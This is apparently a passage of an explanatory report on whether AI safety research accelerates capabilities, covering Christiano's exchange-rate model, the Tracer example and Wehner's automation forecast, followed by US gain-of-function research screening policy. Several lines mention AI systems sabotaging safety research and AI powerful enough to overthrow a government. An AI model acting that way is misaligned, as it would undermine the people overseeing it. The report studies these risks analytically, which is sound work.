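- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano puts it at 1% or 10%, depending on who counts.
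- *B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
- *C* is the exchange rate, meaning how many months of safety progress it takes to offset one month of faster capability progress. He guesses 10.

In one month, the safety field produces one month of safety progress. If its members all worked on capabilities, they would add about *A* months of capability progress. Their accidental contribution is *B* times that, or *A* × *B* months. Each of those months cancels out *C* months of safety progress, so the ratio of harm from side effects to the good that the field does is *A* × *B* × *C*. With Christiano's values, this is between 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 1% and 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 10%.

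Christiano thinks that many people in the safety community believe *B* is closer to 1, or even 10 for good alignment work. With *C* still at 10, their views would lead to very different results:

| Accidental speed-up (*B*) | Harm if *A* = 1% | Harm if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano says that side effects become worth thinking about at *B* = 1 and become a major consideration in choosing projects at *B* = 10. A value above 1 means that safety researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose. This could happen if people who try to understand models discover things that engineers aren't looking for, as Soares expects of successful interpretability research.

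Christiano's own estimate is nearer to 1% of the benefit, because he attributes less than 30% of the world's progress towards powerful AI to capability research, and the rest to factors such as more computing power, experience with products and newly trained staff. He also points out that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the others, where extra people achieve less. He guesses that this would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%. The simplest screening rule, to choose a safer topic, does not account for this loss.

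Christiano sets *C* at 10 because if AI arrives a month sooner, governments, companies and the public lose a month of preparation, just as safety researchers do. *C* is about 10 if there are ten such efforts, each as important as safety research, and much lower if there are only two. He thinks *C* was well below 10 in the past, when hardly anyone was preparing, and will rise as the world responds to AI.

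### One inequality for both models

Carey counts units of work and Christiano counts months, but their models share a single condition. Dividing both sides of *Ks* > *kS* by *KS* gives *s*/*S* > *k*/*K*. The left side is the project's share of the world's safety progress, and the right side is its share of capability progress. Christiano's exchange rate makes the right side count for more:

safety share > *C* × capability share

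Carey's model is the case where *C* = 1. In Christiano's product, an average safety project's capability share is *A* × *B* times its safety share. Substituting this into the inequality and dividing by the safety share gives 1 > *A* × *B* × *C*. Carey's half-and-half project would still pass if *C* were 10, because its safety share is 32 times its capability share. But the most that a project like it could devote to capabilities and still pass would fall from 97% to 76%.

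To apply the inequality to Tracer, suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool accounts for 0.1% of a year's safety progress and 0.002% of a year's capability progress, and that *C* is 10. The weighted harm is 10 × 0.002% = 0.02%, a fifth of the benefit, so the project helps. Tracer moves safety forward by almost nine hours and capabilities by about ten and a half minutes. Multiplied by *C*, those minutes cancel out an hour and three-quarters of safety progress, leaving a gain of about seven hours.

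If engineers get ten times as much out of Tracer, so that its capability share is 0.02%, the weighted harm becomes 10 × 0.02% = 0.2%. That is twice the benefit, so the project is net harmful. The net effect changes sign at a capability share of 0.01%. In Christiano's terms, a project at that threshold has *B* = 1 if safety researchers make up 10% of the field, or *B* = 10 if they make up 1%.

The researchers could hardly tell 0.002% from 0.02% before building the tool, so the calculation is too imprecise to determine whether they should start, but it shows which number to investigate. Comparing models trained with and without Tracer would help narrow down the capability share. Both shares should count only Tracer's counterfactual impact, so the capability share would be smaller if AI companies were about to find the same shortcuts themselves.

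### Whether small advances compound

Counting capability progress in months assumes that a month gained today is still about a month when dangerous systems arrive. Conjecture disagrees, arguing in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that progress compounds, and illustrates this with a roughly exponential curve that gets a slight push early on. Shah replied that the "small" push in Conjecture's graph equaled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. He added that if capabilities really do grow exponentially, a month gained today is still a month later, even with compounding.

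The mathematics supports Shah. Let *L* be the level of AI capability, and suppose that it grows in proportion to itself at a rate *g*:

d*L*/d*t* = *gL*, so *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ · e^(*gt*)

If a project suddenly raises the level by a fraction *j*, the new path is:

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀(1 + *j*) · e^(*gt*) = *L*₀ · e^(*g*(*t* + Δ)), where Δ = ln(1 + *j*) / *g*

The new path is the old path moved earlier by Δ, the time that the project skipped. For example, if capability doubles every twelve months, a 5% jump skips about 26 days, so every level of capability, including the dangerous one, arrives about 26 days early. This remains true even though the vertical gap between the two curves grows about a thousandfold over ten years, which makes the graph look alarming.

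A commenter wondered whether Conjecture's argument might work if growth were faster than exponential. It wouldn't, provided that the speed of progress depends only on the current level. After the jump, the field needs as long to reach the dangerous level as it would have needed had it reached the same point without the jump, so the jump saves only the time the field would have taken to get to that point.

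In practice, the speed of progress also depends on other factors, some of which make a jump matter less. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one such factor is computing power, which keeps growing whatever researchers discover. The model's developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and their research capacity doubles every year. By the end, they can do in about eleven days what took a month at the start, so saving them a month of research at the start lets them finish only about eleven days sooner. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more efficient AI supplies additional automated researchers, while more capable AI only raises the ceiling on what they can achieve. A sudden gain in capability would then save less time if efficiency had yet to catch up.

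Christiano had made a similar guess without a formal model. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the end point forward by only half a year, since companies would still need time to build computers, train staff and develop products. If time near the end were also twice as valuable for safety, the two effects would cancel out. He still thought acceleration had probably become net negative around the time of GPT-3, but less so than people who ignore this effect would expect.

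A jump in capability can also have a larger effect than the time it skips would suggest, if it leads people to invest more. Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts 2 billion dollars of investment, which then grows by 20% a year to more than 12 billion after ten years. Shah questioned why Conjecture was now counting dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same amount no matter when someone made it. But the example does violate the derivation's assumption that progress depends only on the current level of capability.

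Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the dangerous level is ten doublings away, at twelve months each, and that the 5% jump excites investors enough to make growth 2% faster from then on. The field then reaches that level more than three months early, rather than 26 days. Most of those three months come from the faster growth, which has longer to act when the danger is further away, so early advances are worse in this case. The release of ChatGPT is the usual example of such a jump, though people dispute how much safety research contributed to it.

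There is little evidence on how often this happens. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, described preliminary work in which a large advance appeared to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. The dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics. The lesson for Tracer is that a cheaper training method, used quietly, mostly saves time. A public demonstration that persuades investors to put more money into AI could do much more harm than the time saved would suggest.

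### When faster AI might lower risk

A positive exchange rate assumes that faster AI is bad. *Differential technological development*, a 2015 blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, tested this assumption with a model of human extinction. AI brings its own danger, but safe and very advanced AI might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If it comes sooner, humanity spends fewer years exposed to those other dangers.

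The model uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford. The median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points coming from AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, or about 0.165 points a year, and assumed that safe AI would eliminate whatever non-AI risk remained. Developing AI a year sooner therefore avoids 0.165 points of other risk but leaves one year less to prepare. Acceleration would do more harm than good only if losing that year raised the risk from AI by more than 0.165 points, which is 3.3% of the original 5.

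GiveWell found no simple way to estimate how much losing a year of safety research would actually increase the risk from AI. In its example, 20 more years of research would halve that risk from 5% to 2.5%, so each lost year would add 0.125 percentage points. That is less than the 0.165 points saved, so speeding up AI would lower the total risk.

Small changes to the inputs reverse this result. If 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.167 points of risk, slightly more than it removed. The ratio of AI risk to all other risks matters even more. If the two risks were equal, acceleration would do net harm once a lost year raised AI risk by 1.2%, and in GiveWell's example a lost year raises it by 2.5%. If AI were ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, an increase of 0.12% would be enough. Brian Tomasik, a writer who commented on the post, put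 the ratio close to 10 and concluded that the model still counted against speeding up AI.

GiveWell had little confidence in the survey's numbers and listed several other weaknesses in the model. Risks other than AI won't be spread evenly over the century. For example, if a dangerous form of nanotechnology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, getting AI a year earlier wouldn't reduce the danger from nanotechnology. AI may also fail to remove some risks, such as nuclear war. The model covers only extinction and leaves out which country gets advanced AI first.

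The exchange rate, *C*, allows a comparison between this model and the others. In this model, the world loses a year of safety research if AI arrives a year sooner, but benefits from avoiding other risks. *C* is therefore 1 minus the ratio of that benefit to the value of a year's safety research. In GiveWell's example, this is 1 − 0.165/0.125, or about −0.3. With a negative exchange rate, Tracer's help to engineers would count in its favour. Christiano gets a number far above 1 because he also counts the other preparations that a faster arrival would cut short.

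*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) presents an economic model that gives a more general reason to take low or negative values seriously. Faster growth means less time at each level of technology, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. But the conclusion can fail if policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself creates danger, which is what many AI safety researchers fear.

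### Serial and parallel research

Soares rejects the idea that safety progress is a single quantity. In *A note about differential technological development*, he objects when researchers defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. His reason is that some research can't be sped up by adding people.

He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AGI forward by two years would then be fatal, because it would leave only 24 years for the 25-year problems. This is true even of a project that also completes all 900 parallel years, which would look like an enormous success by any count of total work.

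In the inequality, the safety share should measure progress on whatever is holding safety back. Soares thinks this is theoretical work that needs new concepts, and he counts using transparency tools to study existing models closely among the most parallel kinds of research. If he is right, Tracer's 0.1% of safety progress might be worth almost nothing, while each month it took from the theorists would be a serious loss.

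Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment research is serial and capability research parallel, and said Soares had given no real evidence for it. In the discussion of *A note about differential technological development*, a reader asked whether capability research has serial parts too. If it does, a project that speeds up only the parallel parts may not bring AGI any closer. Another reader noted that Soares's examples come mostly from mathematics and theory, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. The answer was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. Interpretability may also have a serial part, since researchers first had to find out how to study language models at all.

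Soares's toy model shows that a ratio can mislead, but it assumes that the serial work takes 25 years. Its result also depends on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI were 40 years away, the serial work could still be finished after losing two years, and if it were ten years away, the four problems could not be solved in time with or without the project. Automated researchers could also change the result, since at 50 times human speed they might finish 25 years of serial work in six months.

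### Which research AI will speed up first

The exchange rate will therefore depend partly on whether AI automates capability research or safety research first. If capability research speeds up well before safety research, capabilities will advance much faster than safety for a period, and each month of preparation before that period becomes more valuable. If safety research speeds up first, lost time could be easier to make up.

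Jan Wehner's 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, predicts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. Wehner scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed up the work more easily. He combined his own judgements with ratings from three AI models, and gave each factor a weight. Averaging his scores over the five areas on each side shows where the difference comes from:

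| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Incentive for companies | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
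| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Feedback is the most important factor. Engineers can easily see whether a model trains faster, but theorists may not know for years whether an idea about alignment was right. Alignment theory has the lowest overall score, 4.04, while interpretability gets 5.53. The main factor in favour of safety research is that it needs less computing power, so additional automated workers would help it more.

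Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights, but it is fairly robust to some changes. Removing the sabotage factor leaves capabilities ahead, and removing the feedback factor leaves them just barely ahead. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to reverse the result on its own. The scores are less secure because they rest on judgement.

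A critic commenting on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* expected feedback on capabilities to get worse because, once AI systems could handle most week-long tasks, developers would need longer tasks to measure improvement, and each test would take weeks. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. The critic accepted that this doesn't apply to making a given model cheaper to run, or to the first stage of training, which already has a quick measure of progress. Wehner was willing to defer to the critic on task length but asked whether the argument covered every area of capability research.

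Recent experiments show that AI can already speed up some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

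Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a harder problem, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one without holding it back. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. AI agents then recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

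All of these tasks had a score that the agents could try to raise, so the results fit Wehner's emphasis on feedback, even though they count against a general lag in safety research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to automate experiments of this kind along with capability research. He groups the design of good measurements separately, with conceptual work, which needs more judgement. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants the safety community to build more benchmarks because AI companies are already automating the capability tasks they can measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) agrees that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, but notes that rapid progress could also push governments to act.

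Christiano's value of 10 dates from early 2023, and he has since become much more worried about the danger. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Both statements suggest a higher exchange rate than in 2023.

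With the first set of invented numbers, Tracer is beneficial until *C* reaches 50, but with the larger capability share it becomes harmful once *C* passes 5. The four researchers also need the exchange rate for January 2028, when Tracer would come out, which could be very different from the rate when they start.

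## How United States biosecurity policy screens dangerous research

Since 2012, the United States government has required some biologists' proposals for federal funding to pass a screen, which it has changed several times, most recently in July 2026. Using Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist or Christiano's product, by contrast, is voluntary.

United States policy originally targeted dual-use research of concern, which is life-sciences research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. Much of the later argument is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Most of this is routine laboratory work, and only a small part concerns dangerous pathogens. Scientists with varied opinions on the risky part agreed at a workshop that it makes up a very small fraction of all biological research (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023,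 *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*). A screen therefore has to find a few dangerous projects among many harmless ones.

### Lists of agents and lists of effects

The idea of screening by type of experiment dates from 2004, when the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report described the dangers of dual-use research and recommended reviewing "experiments of concern" (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, 2025).

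The first government-wide policy came in 2012, during an argument over two studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The studies altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 killed an estimated 60% of the people who caught it from birds, compared with about 1.1% for Covid-19 in the United States.

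Under the 2012 policy, a project needed oversight if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and its researchers could reasonably anticipate one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other research institutions their own duties. The list of agents made the screen easy to apply. All 15 were already "select agents", which laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* that the policy therefore affected only scientists used to assessing risks and dealing with regulators. But the policy did not cover projects with unlisted agents, however dangerous their results might be.

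Adding an agent to a list can also do harm. Health officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that adding the virus that causes Covid-19 to the select agents would burden hospitals and testing sites with inspections and paperwork during a pandemic (*Public Health Preparedness*, 2023). The law lets the officials waive those requirements for at most 60 days.

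In the summer of 2014, two accidents increased the pressure for a broader screen. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had inactivated, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government laboratory's cold room. That October, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until the government worked out a new approach.

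The resulting 2017 framework covered proposals to enhance a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. It applied to any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, rather than to a list of agents. The health department would review such projects before funding them. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

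A definition of this kind can apply to a new pathogen even if no one updates a list, but people can disagree about what it covers. The best-known dispute concerns an NIH-funded EcoHealth Alliance project that included experiments with altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics argue that the 2014 pause should have stopped the work and that the health department should later have reviewed it under the framework. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the framework applied.

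In May 2024, the government combined the two approaches in a policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It would have expanded the list to more than 100 agents and toxins, increased the number of effects to nine, and added a second category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The 2017 framework had required a pathogen to be highly virulent, but the second category required only that it be likely to cause moderate to severe disease. On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which cancelled the policy, stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement. The order returned to the seven effects from 2012 but applied them to any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have significant consequences for society.

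| Policy | Agents | Effects | Result for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven listed effects | Oversight |
| 2017 | Any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease | Spreads more easily or causes worse disease | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 (never took effect) | Over 100 listed agents and toxins, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Nine listed effects, or enhanced pandemic potential | Oversight, with an extra departmental review for pandemic pathogens |
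| 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | Seven listed outcomes, if the consequences could be grave | A ban on federal funding, or review by an independent board |

### A proposal under the 2026 policy

The replacement is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) dated 20 July and published on 28 July. Suppose a university laboratory wants federal money to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a common antibiotic, hoping to design a better one.

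The first decision belongs to the principal investigator, the senior scientist on the grant. Before submitting the proposal, this person must decide whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, might be, or is neither, and confirm the answer in writing. The work must involve a biological agent, which the policy defines so broadly that a mould that spoils bread would qualify. The investigator then considers whether the research could:

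- make the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life;
- disrupt immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- make the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- change which hosts or tissues it infects;
- make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
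- create or recreate an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The tuberculosis project clearly raises the possibility of the third outcome on the list, but the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly, and trade losses in an important farm product. Smaller harms in several sectors can together count as significant, and so can the spread of dangerous information. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, which suggests that an escaped strain would not overwhelm hospitals. But a resistant strain would be harder to treat, so two honest investigators could easily reach different answers.

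The policy distinguishes two classes of research. The government won't fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome on the policy's list. It may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could result in such an outcome, but only after an independent review. The consequences must be equally grave in both classes, which differ in how likely the outcome is or whether the researchers are aiming for it.

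If the tuberculosis investigator decides that the project belongs to neither class, the proposal goes to the funding agency with a negative attestation. The university must designate an official to certify, under penalty of law, that applications are accurate. The agency checks the attestation for every proposal it is considering funding, and can reclassify a project if the university classified it incorrectly.

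If the investigator decides that the project is potentially dangerous, they carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's review entity, a group of at least five people who know the science and have no conflict of interest. The university sends the analysis to the agency. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the investigator and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan can include better cybersecurity, locked laboratories and notice to journals before the team submits a paper. It must also change the experiment itself where necessary so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, even if the team offers to use a safer laboratory.

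The proposal then goes to one government-wide board of officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency makes the decision. Agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days if a project's benefits exceed its risks and it is critical to national security or to the response to a declared emergency.

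Negative attestations don't go through this process, but the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year. Even a 25% audit would, on average, reach only a quarter of the wrong ones, and the agencies' own checks would have to catch the rest.

The duty to screen continues after funding begins. If the tuberculosis work starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the team must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report it can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Universities face similar penalties. Because the penalties apply to mistakes as well as lies, investigators may report doubtful cases or avoid research that could produce them.

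Purely computational research is mostly exempt. A team may use software to design new forms of a biological agent, and the screen applies only when someone proposes to make one. A separate part of the policy bans funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern" and restricts it in countries with weak oversight.

### What the policy leaves to judgement

The policy describes itself as a move from a list-based to a "risk-based approach", but it gives no number for an acceptable risk. Whether research is banned or reviewed depends on whether it poses a "substantial" risk of an outcome, and nobody has said whether that means 1% or 30%. Research has the potential for an outcome only if relevant experts expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy clarifies this a little by excluding outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers don't have to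 express risks and benefits in a common unit, or in numbers at all. In practice, a screening rule determines who must carry out an assessment, and almost everything after that depends on judgement.

It is unclear when reviewers should consider a project's benefits. Under a footnote to the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they should weigh potential medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the negative consequences. An experiment with valuable uses might escape the ban if investigators can do this while classifying it, but otherwise it is prohibited regardless of its benefits.

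Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy is vague enough for implementation to "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In the tuberculosis case, for example, a strict reviewer could argue that any new resistance to a useful drug is a substantial risk with grave potential consequences, while a lenient one could argue that a treatable disease can't have consequences on that scale.

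Guidance from the funding agencies could narrow this range, but the policy is unclear about when it is due. One part gives agencies until 17 November 2026 (120 days) to issue guidance to research institutions, and another gives them until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to issue agency-specific guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, uses the 120-day deadline and says that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will remain paused until both the guidance and the board exist. The board was due by 18 October. By early December, no agency appeared to have published the guidance.

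In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's laboratory safety guidelines from genetic engineering to all biohazards and reducing paperwork for low-risk research. But it concerns how to handle dangerous material, and doesn't explain what counts as a substantial risk under the July policy.

The people who apply these policies had already complained before 2026 that they were vague. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 safety officers, compliance staff and scientists to discuss that year's policy. They supported its goals but found the wording ambiguous, and one participant feared that two institutions would interpret the same rules "very differently". The participants were invited, not randomly sampled, but they included many of those who would have had to carry out the policy. Gillum and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that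 scientists with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. Vague rules give such scientists more room to argue with safety officers.

### How many projects the screens have caught

The number of projects a screen flags gives some indication of its breadth. The published figures are few and cover different periods and kinds of research, so they allow only a rough comparison.

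For the 2014 pause, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered. The 2017 framework produced very few cases. GAO examined the framework in January 2023 and reviewed the records of two awards for research to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible. Both had gone through the health department's review. The Congressional Research Service reported that no other department had set up a review process under the same White House guidance.

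The 2025 executive order caught many more projects. In June of that year, NIH told every scientist and institution it funded to look for dangerous gain-of-function research in their ongoing work, and said it would not accept requests for exceptions. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy, reports that 40 projects were paused that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen also stopped. The twentyfold increase since the framework probably comes mostly from the wider definition and from checking ongoing research as well as new proposals, rather than from an equal rise in the risk from American laboratories.

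These figures don't show how accurate the screens were. Two cases could mean that the framework correctly excluded harmless research, or that dangerous projects never reached the reviewers. The second possibility is a concern because funding agencies had to refer a proposal only if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and GAO found that the health department had given them no standard for deciding. GAO asked for one in 2023, but the department had still not provided it by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

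The health department also keeps most of its records private. It has not said how many proposals agencies referred for review and then retracted, and it no longer has a working website listing the projects it approved. It tells other parts of the government how many higher-risk projects it supports, but does not publish the number. The department says it keeps reviews of individual proposals private to protect the scientists and allow frank discussion. Publishing them could also reveal dangerous methods or let competitors steal ideas, but publishing totals would carry few of these risks. The board created by the 2026 policy must report publicly on its recommendations every year, which should provide better data than any earlier screen did.

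### Fifteen papers out of 20,000

Godbold and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract, rather than counting the projects that reviewers had flagged. They used software to remove papers about human genes, then read the remaining titles and abstracts themselves to find research that met the government's seven criteria.

| Stage | Papers left |
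|---|---|
| Use the term "gain of function" | 20,099 |
| Not only about human genes | 5,346 |
| Seem to concern dangerous research | 145 |
| Report experiments, not just opinions or reviews | 86 |
| Concern something other than drug resistance | 39 |
| Meet at least one of the criteria | 15 |

That is about one paper in 1,340. The usual meaning of "gain of function" explains most of the gap, since more than 73% of the papers concern mutations in conditions such as cancer and diseases of the nervous system and involve no microbe. A ban that relied on the term alone would therefore cover a lot of harmless medical research.

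Twelve of the 15 papers concern viruses or bacteria, including HIV, hepatitis C and *Staphylococcus aureus*, and none of these viruses or bacteria is a select agent. The 2012 policy listed only select agents, so it would have required no oversight for any of the twelve. Whether that was a mistake depends on how dangerous the experiments were. Godbold and colleagues classified papers by the seven effects, but the 2026 policy makes grave consequences for society a further condition for oversight, so some of the 15 might not need oversight under it either.

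The total depends on how strictly a reader applies the criteria. The 47 experimental papers on drug resistance are not among the 15, because most of them study resistance that arose naturally and don't involve transferring genes to another microbe. But in five of them, researchers produced resistance in the laboratory to study it. Read literally, the third outcome on the government's list covers such research, as it would cover the hypothetical tuberculosis project. Counting those five papers would raise the total from 15 to 20.

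Searching for the term also misses many papers. Godbold and colleagues separately collected 62 papers in which scientists moved a gene or other sequence into a different species of microbe, giving it a new ability linked to disease. Only 12 used "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so a search for the phrase would have missed 50. Not all 50 are dangerous. In some, the microbe only became better at sticking to cells, which Godbold and colleagues don't think meets any of the criteria on its own. Even so, they conclude that most research that could count as dangerous isn't called gain of function. The 15 papers therefore can't be used to estimate how much dangerous research there is.

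Experts also disagree about individual cases. The blog post *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review in which three biodefence specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, assessed 22 papers on viruses. All three considered nine papers dangerous and six not dangerous, but they split on the other seven. The post's writer has worked with several of the researchers involved. The task would be harder under the 2026 policy, because investigators and reviewers must predict an experiment's results, which the specialists could read in the papers.

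Godbold and colleagues propose giving reviewers a catalogue of genetic sequences and what each one does to a host. This could make classifications more consistent, but it would not let reviewers estimate how likely an outbreak is. As Godbold and colleagues point out, nobody can predict an organism's risk to public health from the presence of such sequences alone.

### Lost research and remaining danger

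Many microbiologists think the 2026 policy will stop too much research. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would leave the country less able to handle infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would prefer investment in safe facilities and training, though he welcomed the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

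ASM's statement doesn't estimate how much useful research the country would lose. Its best evidence is the tuberculosis projects paused in 2025, because tuberculosis seems unlikely to cause the sudden, uncontrollable outbreak that the policy is supposed to prevent. Godbold and colleagues think scientists probably already hesitate to propose important studies of how pathogens spread and cause disease because they don't know how agencies will apply the rules. This effect would be harder to measure, because an idea that a scientist drops before writing a proposal never appears in any count of the projects the screen has stopped.

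The government's supporters can point out that the benefits are uncertain too. GAO's 2026 review found that risky gain-of-function research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement about the risks, but not about how far the research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. However, GAO based these findings on only eight expert interviews and 11 relevant publications, seven of them commentaries, and its 2023 report had credited "this type of research" with the development of influenza vaccines.

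Some critics would accept these experiments only when safer methods can't provide the same benefits. These might include working with weakened viruses, developing vaccines that protect against many strains, or using computer models. Virologists reply that substitutes often behave differently from the real virus, and defenders of gain-of-function research argue that only such experiments can prove that a natural virus can acquire pandemic potential. Other critics don't think any precaution is good enough. Evans, whom Gillum and colleagues cite, argues that some of the experiments are indefensible because no safety measure can fully allow for human error and organisational failure.

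For these critics, the policy's biggest gap is that the ban covers only federally funded research. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector carries out about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must also check their privately funded research and report risky projects, but screening is voluntary for everyone else. Extending the ban to private research would need a new law. The Congressional Research Service warns that restrictions could also push scientists into companies or into countries with weaker rules. If so, refusing a grant would move the danger rather than remove it. Neither the seven outcomes nor the test of societal consequences requires anyone to estimate how often this happens, which is a question of replaceability.

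The risk-benefit assessment is the obvious place to consider such questions, but researchers disagree about how much it can achieve. Some doubt that any assessment can reliably show whether the risks of this research exceed its benefits, because data are scarce, the important events lie in the future and people tolerate different amounts of risk. Nobody collects all reports of laboratory accidents in one place, so even the chance of an escape is hard to estimate. Others reply that scientists in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data, and that biologists can do the same.

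## Numerical risk assessments of pathogen research

After the White House paused some gain-of-function funding in October 2014, scientists on both sides of the argument tried to quantify the harm the research might cause. They published in the same journal and started from the same accident records, but their estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million.

### An estimate from accident records

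Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how an estimate might work. They considered experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and multiplied three terms:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

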